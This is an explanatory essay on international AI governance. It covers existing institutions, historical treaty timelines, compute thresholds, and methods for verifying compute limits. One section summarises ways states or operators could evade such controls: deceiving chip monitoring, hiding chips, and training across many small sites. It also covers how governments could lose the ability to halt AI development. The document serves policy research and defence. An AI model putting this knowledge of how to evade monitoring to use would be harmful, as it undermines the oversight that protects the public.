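# International AI governance institutions: the cost of building them late and the record of cross-border coordination

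## What international AI institutions are meant to do

International AI governance is the effort by states to agree on how people build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence where the effects cross borders. Much of it runs through international institutions, which are standing arrangements between states with agreed rules or procedures, whether or not they have their own staff and building. The World Health Organization is one, and so is the G7, a group of seven rich democracies with no headquarters. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of proposals for new AI bodies, uses the term just as broadly and also counts the small secretariats that administer a single treaty. As of December 2026, about a dozen such institutions deal with AI. Most exist to hold discussions, publish or share information, and none can enter a developer's premises or punish a state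 that breaks its commitments.

### One model, three countries

Suppose a hospital in Ghana wants software to draft its discharge letters. A local firm picks R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter the trained numbers that determine its behaviour. Running it well takes specialised chips (GPUs), which are scarce in most of the world. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. So the firm rents machines in a German data centre, adjusts the model there and sells the service to the hospital, all of which are ordinary steps.

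Then wrong doses start to appear in the letters. Ghana can order the hospital to stop, but its officials have no right to question engineers in China or inspect a server in Germany. German regulators have authority over the data centre, but its owner only rents out machines. China can regulate DeepSeek, but DeepSeek cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and it never saw the adjustments. Those adjustments may be the whole problem. Gomes reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove a model's safeguards.

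An externality is a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that dangerous capabilities in powerful models create "global externalities", because the country that hosts the developer does not bear all the harm and so has less reason to prevent it. Companies can also move to wherever the rules are lightest. Where each country writes its own rules, a firm that sells in forty countries faces forty sets of rules. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives this as one reason for countries to coordinate.

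The world may not need a new organisation. Maas and Villalobos list several alternatives. A jurisdiction with a large market can regulate alone, and its rules then affect everyone who wants to sell there. International lawyers often argue that human rights law and the law of state responsibility already cover AI. Existing agencies for shipping, aviation or telecommunications could each govern AI in their own field. Maas and Villalobos warn that states have lately tended to prefer these routes to founding new bodies, and that proposals based on organisations of the 1940s and 1950s often take too little account of how much has changed. In the Ghanaian hospital's case, existing law probably settles who owes the patient compensation, but it is much less help in getting evidence from two foreign jurisdictions.

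### Promises, treaties and checks

Most agreements between states on AI are soft law, meaning principles, declarations and codes that states or companies endorse without a legal duty to follow them. An observatory at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, has recorded more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, and GPPi notes that the vast majority are non-binding. States can agree on soft law quickly, and it can still change behaviour. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Maas, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman points out that human rights norms grew in the twentieth century partly because states began with commitments that many of them joined and that required little of them.

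A treaty is a written agreement that creates legal duties for the states that join it. Negotiators settle a text, and governments sign it to signal that they intend to join. A state formally accepts the treaty's duties by ratifying it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament first. The treaty binds these states once it enters into force, usually after a minimum number of them have ratified it. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature. Its duties apply only to states that ratify it. It is a framework convention, a kind of treaty that sets aims and procedures first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols.

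Treaties bind states, and they reach a company only when a state turns the duty into national law. That gap matters for AI because a few private firms decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. Chesterman finds this gap in the wording of the Global Digital Compact, a declaration that UN members adopted in 2024. Governments committed to bringing their digital legislation into line with international law, but only asked technology companies to respect human rights.

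Verification means checking, by inspection, records or technical means, that a party does what it has agreed to do. It is separate from punishment. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can report that a state has hidden nuclear material, but the UN Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions.

Inspectors also need something to measure, and in AI this is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and poses systemic risk. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 317 years to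 reach that threshold. Ten thousand such chips running at full efficiency would need less than twelve days, which is why training on this scale happens in large data centres. Such thresholds are aimed at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier this year will soon be ordinary.

### Seven jobs for an institution

Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models, based on the job each body would do.

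Scientific consensus-building gives governments a shared account of the facts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this by having scientists assess the published research, and its motto is to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". An AI panel has a harder task because climate researchers have rich data and well-understood mechanisms, while people who study digital technology often depend on what companies choose to release.

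Political consensus-building and norm-setting is the work of finding a common response among governments that may agree on the facts but still want different things. The best-known example is the yearly conferences of the parties to the UN climate convention, where delegates test compromises, put pressure on countries that are lagging and sometimes settle informal standards while a formal negotiation is stalled. Deciding whom to invite is difficult because a forum open to every country is slow and tends to agree only on what the least willing will accept, while a small group of like-minded countries may leave out one, such as China, without which the agreement means little. Chesterman observes that in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the states most able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding limits.

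Coordinating policy and regulation is less exciting but often more useful. An aircraft can fly from Nairobi to Paris under largely the same rules on crew licences and radio procedure because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets common standards, which national authorities write into their own law. Other coordinating bodies help governments carry out policy, or certify that a country's regulator is competent. The review found that technical experts from the United States and China cooperate readily on technical standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. This suggests that coordination on AI might work for technical standards.

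Enforcement of standards or restrictions is the most disputed model. It includes bans, export controls, licences, registers of sensitive materials, and inspection. The IAEA is the standard example, and "an IAEA for AI" has become a stock phrase. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It lists the usual objections to the comparison, which are that AI is a general-purpose technology while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, that software is hard to detect, that private companies do much of the development, and that experts disagree about how large the risks are. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This is a good argument for studying the history but a weaker one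 for an AI inspectorate, whose advocates still have to specify what inspectors would track. Many of them name advanced chips, as the nearest equivalent to uranium and plutonium.

Some international institutions exist to respond to emergencies or to spot them before they happen. Maas and Villalobos put the Financial Stability Board in their category of stabilisation and emergency response. Its members, who include central bankers, finance ministries and regulators, look for weaknesses that could bring down banks in more than one country. Early warning also belongs in this category. For example, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident commits its parties to tell other countries about a radioactive release that could cross a border. The worry with AI is that warnings would be too slow, since one about a dangerous open-weight model would go out after thousands of people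 had copied it.

In joint research, states pool money and talent. The usual example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A shared AI project might concentrate on safety research, or build advanced systems for all its members so that they have less reason to race. The extreme version is a monopoly, in which the joint project goes ahead and everyone else stops. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed. Critics of the milder versions fear that a joint laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies with the most advanced models, and that it would be one more place from which a model could leak.

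The last type of institution distributes benefits and access. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, pools money to get vaccines to poorer countries. Access to risky goods can come with conditions, as with the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel. AI is awkward to distribute because the same model may help a clinic and a criminal. In a sense, the sharing has begun without any institution. Gomes argues that open-weight models are already one of the main ways for countries without GPUs to gain AI capacity of their own, and they come with no enforceable safety conditions.

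One organisation can do several of these jobs, and combining them may make an agreement easier to negotiate. The IAEA both inspects nuclear sites and helps states use nuclear energy. Ho and colleagues see a similar bargain for AI, in which governments get access to the technology in return for accepting the rules.

### The bodies that exist in December 2026

AI has what scholars call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with no single body above them. Membership has been uneven, with only the G7 countries belonging to all seven of the most important initiatives, according to a 2024 UN estimate that Chesterman cites. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports in *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* that 118 countries belonged to none of them.

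The United Nations has since given every country a seat, but little power. The General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on 26 August 2025, according to the OECD's *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). *International Organisations and AI*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, describes the panel as a permanent body that writes annual assessments. The panel's findings feed a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought together all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

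China has backed a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its aims as cooperation and safe, fair and beneficial AI, and inspection is not among them.

The newest arrangement is between the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Its topics include how to test advanced models before release and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). On 20 November President Trump announced that the two countries would also set up "joint guardrails",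 but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them. The two governments have also reportedly agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but they did not put this in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The European Union's AI Act binds companies, but it is the law of a single market. For the wider arrangements below, "bind" means to create legal duties about AI.

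| Body or process | Since | Members | Function | Can it bind, inspect or sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019 | OECD countries and other governments that endorse them | Shared norms | No |
| Global Partnership on AI | 2020 | A selective group of governments | Policy coordination and applied research | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | UNESCO member states | Shared norms | No |
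| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | 2023 | G7 | Code of conduct and reporting for companies | No |
| AI summits | November 2023 | Governments and companies that the host invites | Declarations and voluntary commitments | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks; several have changed their names) | 2024 | Ten founding members, including the EU | Shared testing methods | No |
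| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | States in and beyond Europe, and the EU | Legal duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binds parties that ratify, once in force; no inspections or sanctions |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | August 2025 | 40 experts | Annual scientific assessment | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | August 2025; first session July 2026 | 193 UN member states | Political discussion | No |
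| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), Shanghai | Agreement signed July 2026 | 29 founding states | Cooperation and governance | No such power among its announced aims |
| US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | Agreed September 2026 | United States and China | Exchange on testing; incident channel | No |

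## How long international institutions take to build

An institution's lead time runs from the first serious proposal to the day it performs its function, which for an inspectorate is the day of its first on-site inspection. The IAEA's lead time was sixteen years, from June 1946, when the United States proposed international control of nuclear energy in the Baruch Plan, to 1962, when the agency first inspected a research reactor in Norway. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* presents the agency's creation as impressively fast because it counts only the four years of negotiations that followed a second American proposal in 1953.

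### Where the years go

A proposal first has to get onto the agenda of enough governments. The atomic bomb put nuclear energy on the agenda at once. AI took longer, but almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 raised it, according to an internal UN report cited by the newsletter Regroup Playbook. Türkiye asked for a UN convention and Singapore for a framework convention. More than 30 countries backed a declaration urging states to explore whether AI needs a new institution.

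Governments then need a mandate, which is a decision about who will negotiate and on what. They can agree on one quickly, as when the UN approved an atomic energy commission in January 1946, five months after Hiroshima. The scope of the mandate often matters more than its date. When diplomats began talks on chemical and biological weapons in 1968, they soon found it too hard to deal with both together. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says they dealt with biological weapons first, partly because many people thought such weapons had little military use.

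Negotiation usually takes longest, and little of that time is spent on drafting. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who represented France in the nuclear talks, recalls in *When the IAEA was born* that the UN commission held more than 200 meetings before it gave up in 1948. The Soviet Union would not accept international ownership of the nuclear industry, and it had started its first reactor four days before the Americans forced a vote on their plan. President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal, known as Atoms for Peace, in a speech on 8 December 1953. The Soviet government did not agree to join until after August 1955. Twelve countries then settled a draft in four weeks in early 1956, and 81 countries adopted the final text that October. So about 20 of the 34 months between Eisenhower's speech and the agreed text were spent getting the Soviet Union to take part.

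Signing a treaty is easy, but ratification can be slower because parliaments have to find time for it. Seventy states signed the IAEA's Statute three days after its adoption, according to *Atoms for Peace*, a law review article on the new agency. The Statute was in force nine months after signature, and by then 26 countries had ratified it, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017). The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons and provides for inspections, needed 65 ratifications and took almost four years to get them. But the number of ratifications required is a poor predictor of the wait. The Convention on the Rights of the Child and a convention on underwater cultural heritage each needed 20, yet the first was in force in nine months and the second took more than seven years.

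The date a treaty enters into force mostly reflects when enough countries ratified it. The Chicago Convention on civil aviation took effect 30 days after its 26th ratification, and the chemical weapons treaty 180 days after its 65th, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

At that point an institution exists in law but may be unable to do anything. David Fischer, who worked for the IAEA from its start, writes in *Looking back* that in 1957 the agency had no prospect of soon carrying out any of the four main tasks Eisenhower had given it. Its board met six or seven times in 1958, often for a week, and argued about questions such as who should represent China. In 1959 the inspections division consisted of five professionals and two secretaries, with no inspectors and nothing to inspect, according to *IAEA safeguards* by Grumm, a former head of the agency's inspection work.

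Staff also need working procedures. The IAEA's board approved the first rules for inspections in January 1961, and they covered only reactors below a certain size. In 1970 the agency drew up a much wider system, because the new Non-Proliferation Treaty required checks on all peaceful nuclear activities in the states without nuclear weapons that joined it. Grumm describes several more years of work to turn phrases such as "timely detection" and "significant quantity" into numbers inspectors could use. Anyone who sets up an AI inspectorate will have to do the same for "high-impact capabilities". Even the wider system concentrated on what states declared. According to the IAEA, the board did not approve a model agreement aimed at hidden activities as well until May 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

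### Six founding histories

The table gives the main dates for six agreements. The Chicago Convention created ICAO, the civil aviation agency, and the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

| Agreement | Start of the count | Signature | Entry into force | Signature to force | Start to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Chicago conference, late 1944 | 7 December 1944 | 4 April 1947 | 2.3 years | 2.4 years |
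| IAEA | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | 26 October 1956 | 29 July 1957 | 0.8 years | 11.1 years (3.6 from Atoms for Peace) |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1963, when US and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge | 1 July 1968 | March 1970 | 1.7 years | About 7 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Joint talks with chemical weapons, 1968 | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | 3.0 years | About 7 years |
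| Montreal Protocol | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, March 1985 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 1.3 years | 3.8 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Joint talks with biological weapons, 1968 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 4.3 years | About 29 years |

The starting dates in this table are uncertain. UNODA counts 12 years of negotiation on chemical weapons, which puts the start around 1980 and cuts the total to about 17 years. For the ozone layer, counting from 1974, when two chemists first published their warning, would give more than 14 years. The dates of signature and entry into force are much more certain, and the gap between them ranges from nine months to a little over four years.

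A larger sample gives similar results. Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that works on intellectual property, compiled the dates of 21 treaties that are not mainly about that subject, and reports an average of 3.4 years from agreement to entry into force, with a median of 1.9. The list wrongly dates the entry into force of the ban on anti-personnel mines to March 2009 instead of March 1999. Correcting this lowers the average to 2.9 years and the median to 1.8. The average covers only the 19 treaties that have a figure. One of the other two had not entered into force when the group made its list, so the average excludes the kind of case that would raise it most. It also excludes the time spent negotiating each treaty.

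Trade agreements give some idea of how long international negotiations take. The Peterson Institute, a Washington economics institute, looked at 20 bilateral US trade deals. On average, they took a year and a half to agree and more than three and a half years from launch to implementation, as Hutt reports in *With Brexit in mind, just how long do trade deals take to agree?*. The deal with Jordan took four months to agree. The one with Panama took more than three years to agree and eight and a half to implement. Each deal involved only two governments, and the United States had a practised team and a standard text. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which involved twelve countries, took about eight years from first talks to signature.

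### The same years in AI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. It defines length as the hours a skilled person would need. Several estimates from 2026, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, found that this length doubles about every four months. At this rate, it would grow about 1,000-fold in 3.4 years, 400-fold in the corrected average of 2.9 years, and 40-fold in the median of 1.8 years. If models could complete one-hour tasks when governments signed a treaty, then 2.9 years later, when it entered into force, new models could complete tasks that take a person ten working weeks.

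I would not want to lean on the exact multiples, and neither should a negotiator.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's series since 2019 gives a doubling time of about seven months, which means five doublings in 2.9 years, or growth by a factor of about 30. Its January 2026 estimate for progress since 2024 was 89 days, which means twelve doublings over the same period, or a factor of about 4,000. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the best models had reached that level by May 2026, so METR can no longer use those tasks to determine which rate holds.

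For a treaty with a compute threshold, the size of training runs is a more direct measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. At that rate, it grows nearly 80 times in 2.9 years. If negotiators set the threshold at the size of the largest training run at the time, many ordinary models could be above it by the time the treaty took effect. Other parts of a treaty, such as a duty to warn neighbours about an accident, go out of date more slowly.

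Whether an institution arrives too late also depends on when the most serious risks come, and forecasters disagree widely about that. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 as the date for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which used a more demanding definition and assumed arrival before 2100, gave a median of 2050. If governments seriously proposed an AI inspectorate today and moved as fast as the IAEA did between Atoms for Peace and its first inspection, inspectors would start work around 2035. That would be too late if the Metaculus forecast is right, but about fifteen years early if the panel's median is right.

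### What made the fast cases fast

The delegates in Chicago expected ratification to be slow, so they also signed an interim agreement creating a provisional aviation body. It worked from mid-1945 until the permanent one replaced it in April 1947. (ICAO's own pages differ on whether it began in June or August 1945.) Similarly, a preparatory commission for the chemical weapons treaty first met in February 1993, less than a month after the treaty opened for signature, and set up a provisional secretariat, as Stock describes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The inspectorate could therefore build on this work in 1997, whereas the IAEA had to start from nothing in 1957. Provisional bodies have limits. The aviation one could only advise and coordinate, and no state had to admit a chemical weapons inspector before the treaty was in force.

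Small drafting groups also save time. The twelve countries that drafted the IAEA's Statute included the Soviet Union and India as well as the Western powers, so most of the serious objections came up early. When the draft went to a conference of 81 countries, any amendment needed a two-thirds majority, and few passed. The conference still nearly failed because India objected to the agency's power over nuclear material that a country had produced for itself, and the Soviet Union sided with India. Goldschmidt and a Swiss colleague wrote a compromise, and the American delegation asked for 48 hours to consider it. The compromise gave the wider membership a real concession without reopening the whole text.

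It also helps to postpone the most divisive dispute. In Chicago the United States wanted open competition between airlines, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never really settled the question, and countries later traded landing rights in bilateral deals. Technical matters were less divisive. "Everybody is against bad weather", the American delegate Fiorello La Guardia told reporters. Ten subcommittees drafted technical standards in a few weeks, according to IFATCA's *Back to the Future*, a history from the air traffic controllers' federation.

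However, postponing a dispute can make it harder to settle. The states that agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 left out verification. SIPRI reported in 1997 that negotiators were still trying to add it, 22 years after the ban took effect, and that advances in biotechnology had made their job harder. The chemical weapons talks took much longer, partly because they kept verification in. An AI agreement without inspections could probably be reached quickly too, since the new Shanghai organisation went from proposal to signature in about a year.

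Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that strong AI institutions may take years or decades to build, but argues that governments can build them in steps and have already taken the first ones. Nuclear safeguards also developed in steps, and it took 27 years to get from the 1970 system to one designed to find hidden sites.

### Whether reform needs a crisis

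Chesterman writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". His examples are the two world wars, which led to the League of Nations and the United Nations; the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which preceded the IAEA; and the gas attacks of the First World War, which helped create the taboo against chemical weapons. If he is right, there may be little point in pressing for a strong AI institution before a crisis.

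The dates support the weaker claim that a crisis can prompt governments to act but may not quickly produce an effective agreement. Hiroshima led to a proposal within a year, but it failed. According to Goldschmidt, American policy changed in 1953 mainly because Washington wanted to start détente and disarmament. Secrecy had also stopped working, as the Soviet Union was catching up, Britain had tested a bomb and France had decided to build plutonium reactors. Gas caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, yet the 1925 treaty banned only its use, and a ban on having chemical weapons took until 1993. A crisis can also leave governments less able to act. In the 1930s Italy used gas in Abyssinia, and other countries failed to agree on a response. A disarmament conference that had been discussing a ban on chemical weapons stopped work in January 1936 as relations in Europe and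 Asia got worse.

Where a crisis did help, negotiators had already done much of the work. They had agreed the basic structure of a chemical weapons treaty in 1984, and from 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union held talks in which they began to exchange details of their stockpiles. The threat of gas attacks in the 1991 Gulf War then helped negotiators finish the treaty in September 1992. Without the earlier work, they probably could not have finished it within a year and a half of the war.

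The ozone treaties are the best evidence against Chesterman's rule, and he cites the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action. States signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The convention contained few firm duties, and cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came in the Montreal Protocol, after the discovery. Alarm about the hole may well have helped produce those cuts, but governments already had a treaty to attach them to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is another partial exception, because it was meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons when that spread had only begun. Neither treaty remade the global order as the United Nations did, so Chesterman's claim still holds for change on that scale.

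### Whether AI could speed up the work

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that AI would speed up diplomacy enough to match its effect on research. They expect advanced AI to speed up technology much more than it speeds up people, and compare the result to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They think AI advisers might help a good deal, but the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions would still delay important decisions. As a small example, they note that American regulators held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after its trial results came out, possibly in part because they had to announce such meetings 15 days ahead.

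Their argument concerns high-stakes decisions in general, and it fits the diplomatic record fairly well. It took twenty months to bring the Soviet Union into the IAEA, and slow drafting was not the reason. But AI seems able to shorten some of the work behind other delays, such as the years IAEA staff spent designing inspection methods and deciding what counted as timely detection. Notice periods are rules that governments can change. Verification held up the chemical weapons talks for years, and a cheaper or less intrusive way to check compliance might have removed part of the dispute.

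MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the more radical possibility of "treaty bots", AI systems that would verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties. Rivals who could rely on such a system would have less need to trust each other. But they would first have to agree on who builds it, who may inspect it and what it does when it finds a breach. Diplomats spent years on much the same questions in the nuclear and chemical talks.

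## Which means of control weaken as AI advances

Plans for AI inspections mostly rely on tracking advanced chips, because algorithms and data leave few traces, while a large training run uses a lot of electricity. Very few companies can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits.

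Finished chips are concentrated too. According to figures Gomes cites from the research group Epoch AI, about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance is in the United States and about 15% is in China. Anyone trying to find out who could train a frontier model therefore has fairly few places to look.

This could change before an inspectorate opens. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and experts disagree about how far behind it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites one assessment that China is "generations behind" in key segments and another that its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. If several countries could make frontier chips, a chip register would need all of them to cooperate.

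### How inspectors would check a limit

Suppose states agree not to train any model above a certain size. Each government would declare its large data centres and the number of chips in them. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none were removed. Chip factories would report each new chip to keep these counts up to date.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, without learning the operator's trade secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one approach, called "compute accounting". The operator records every job its chips run, and inspectors rerun some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the results match the records, and the records account for nearly all the hours the chips could have worked, too little time remains for a forbidden training run.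 Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

An audit like this fails if the operator can rewrite the records afterwards. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a short cryptographic fingerprint of all data passing through and send inspectors only the fingerprints. Inspectors could later request the data behind any fingerprint, and a separate secure facility would check it. The device is still a design, but the team estimates a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few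 months.

Finding chips that nobody has declared is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, working from public documents and satellite images, located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. The project looked only for large facilities, and governments with intelligence services could probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to be the first part of verification to fail as AI advances, because a violation will need fewer chips and a small site is hard to tell from an ordinary building.

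Scher and Thiergart think inspections could start immediately, while the vast majority of other methods need years of research. Baker, Kulp and colleagues reach a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper for RAND, an American research institute. They think states could eventually have six largely independent layers of checks. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work) and need little preparation. The other three rely on chips and sensors, and a determined state could probably get round them until engineers solve a long list of problems. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. The table combines these assessments.

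| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | Ready now, if states grant access |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Nearly ready, but nobody knows how effective they would be |
| Power readings and cloud companies' billing records | Ready now for rough checks |
| Software that estimates a chip's location | Near-term |
| Proof that a training run happened as declared | Needs research |
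| Meters and off-switches inside chips | Need research |
| Digital locks that several governments must open before a large training run | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Engineers can do this work while diplomats negotiate. An inspectorate on the IAEA's timetable would open in 2035, so engineers would have to start between 2027 and the middle of 2029 to have the meters in place by then.

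Ansari recommends holding the hardware to the standard that the IAEA applies, under which a state may be able to tamper with the equipment but will leave evidence that inspectors can find.

### Fifteen ways to lose control

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments could still stop AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt. The paper uses a draft agreement to prevent premature superintelligence as its model. Members of the agreement would ban training above a compute threshold, move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such a regime infeasible and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

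| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Operators learn to deceive chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | – |
| Thresholds | – | Developers can train across many small sites; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | – | – | Someone builds one; someone releases one; one spreads by itself |
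| Political feasibility | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody deters violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between states | – |

Only four of the 15 developments are reversible, and three of those are political. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear monitoring under the START treaties despite deep distrust. If states stopped trusting the monitoring equipment, they could switch their chips off and let inspectors confirm they were off, though they would lose the income from them. The five developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or files that people can copy, such as a better training method that has become public.

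The losses also make one another worse. When algorithms improve, each chip that governments have lost track of can do more.

Barnett's ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and governments might recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. This is a good argument for inexpensive precautions but a weaker one for expensive precautions, because it would apply equally well in any year.

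### A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP

Algorithms improve, so each year developers need less compute to produce the same capability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Belfield describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for giving a training run extra scrutiny. If a treaty set its limit there today to prevent a capability that takes that much compute, then after three years developers would need 1/27 as much at the low rate and 1/216,000 as much at the high rate.

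The table converts this into time on 1,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second at full efficiency. Real training runs are less efficient, so they would take longer.

| Years after the limit is set | Compute needed (3 times less each year) | Time on 1,000 chips | Compute needed (60 times less each year) | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2 years | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2 years |
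| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 13 months | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 19 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 months | 2.8 × 10²² | 8 hours |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 weeks | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 8 minutes |

By the third year at the high rate, one chip could do the job in less than a week. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible around this point, when somebody could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer GPU.

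The estimates differ so much partly because good data are scarce. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both by finding models that match an earlier model's capabilities with less compute and by estimating how much capability rises for a fixed amount of compute. It had too few models of different sizes to determine whether progress is faster for large models than for small ones. The estimates also depend on which capability researchers choose. Gomes cites an Epoch AI analysis of a related quantity, the price of running a model at a given level of performance, which fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the benchmark. A small model trained on a large model's outputs can also look very efficient unless researchers count the compute that went into the large model.

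At the high rate, a fixed threshold would be nearly useless by the time an average treaty took effect, 2.9 years after signature. At the low rate, inspectors who arrived after three years would still be looking for hundreds of chips rather than one. But an inspectorate that followed the IAEA's timetable would start work about nine years from now, when the low rate would have compounded to a factor of nearly 20,000 and a single chip could do the work in about two months. So even the most favourable estimate leaves enough time only for an institution that governments build much faster than the IAEA, or for one that does not depend mainly on counting chips.

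Neither rate has to continue. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so limits on compute may also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens those limits, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. Governments could also restrict the research itself, and Barnett thinks they would have to for restraint to last more than a few months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including ways to look for covert projects. These checks would be much more intrusive than counting chips, because inspectors would examine what scientists work on.

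A treaty could also let officials change the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel adjust it whenever a new model reaches a known level of performance with less compute. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its threshold without a new law. But each reduction brings more data centres under the rules, and eventually universities and small firms.

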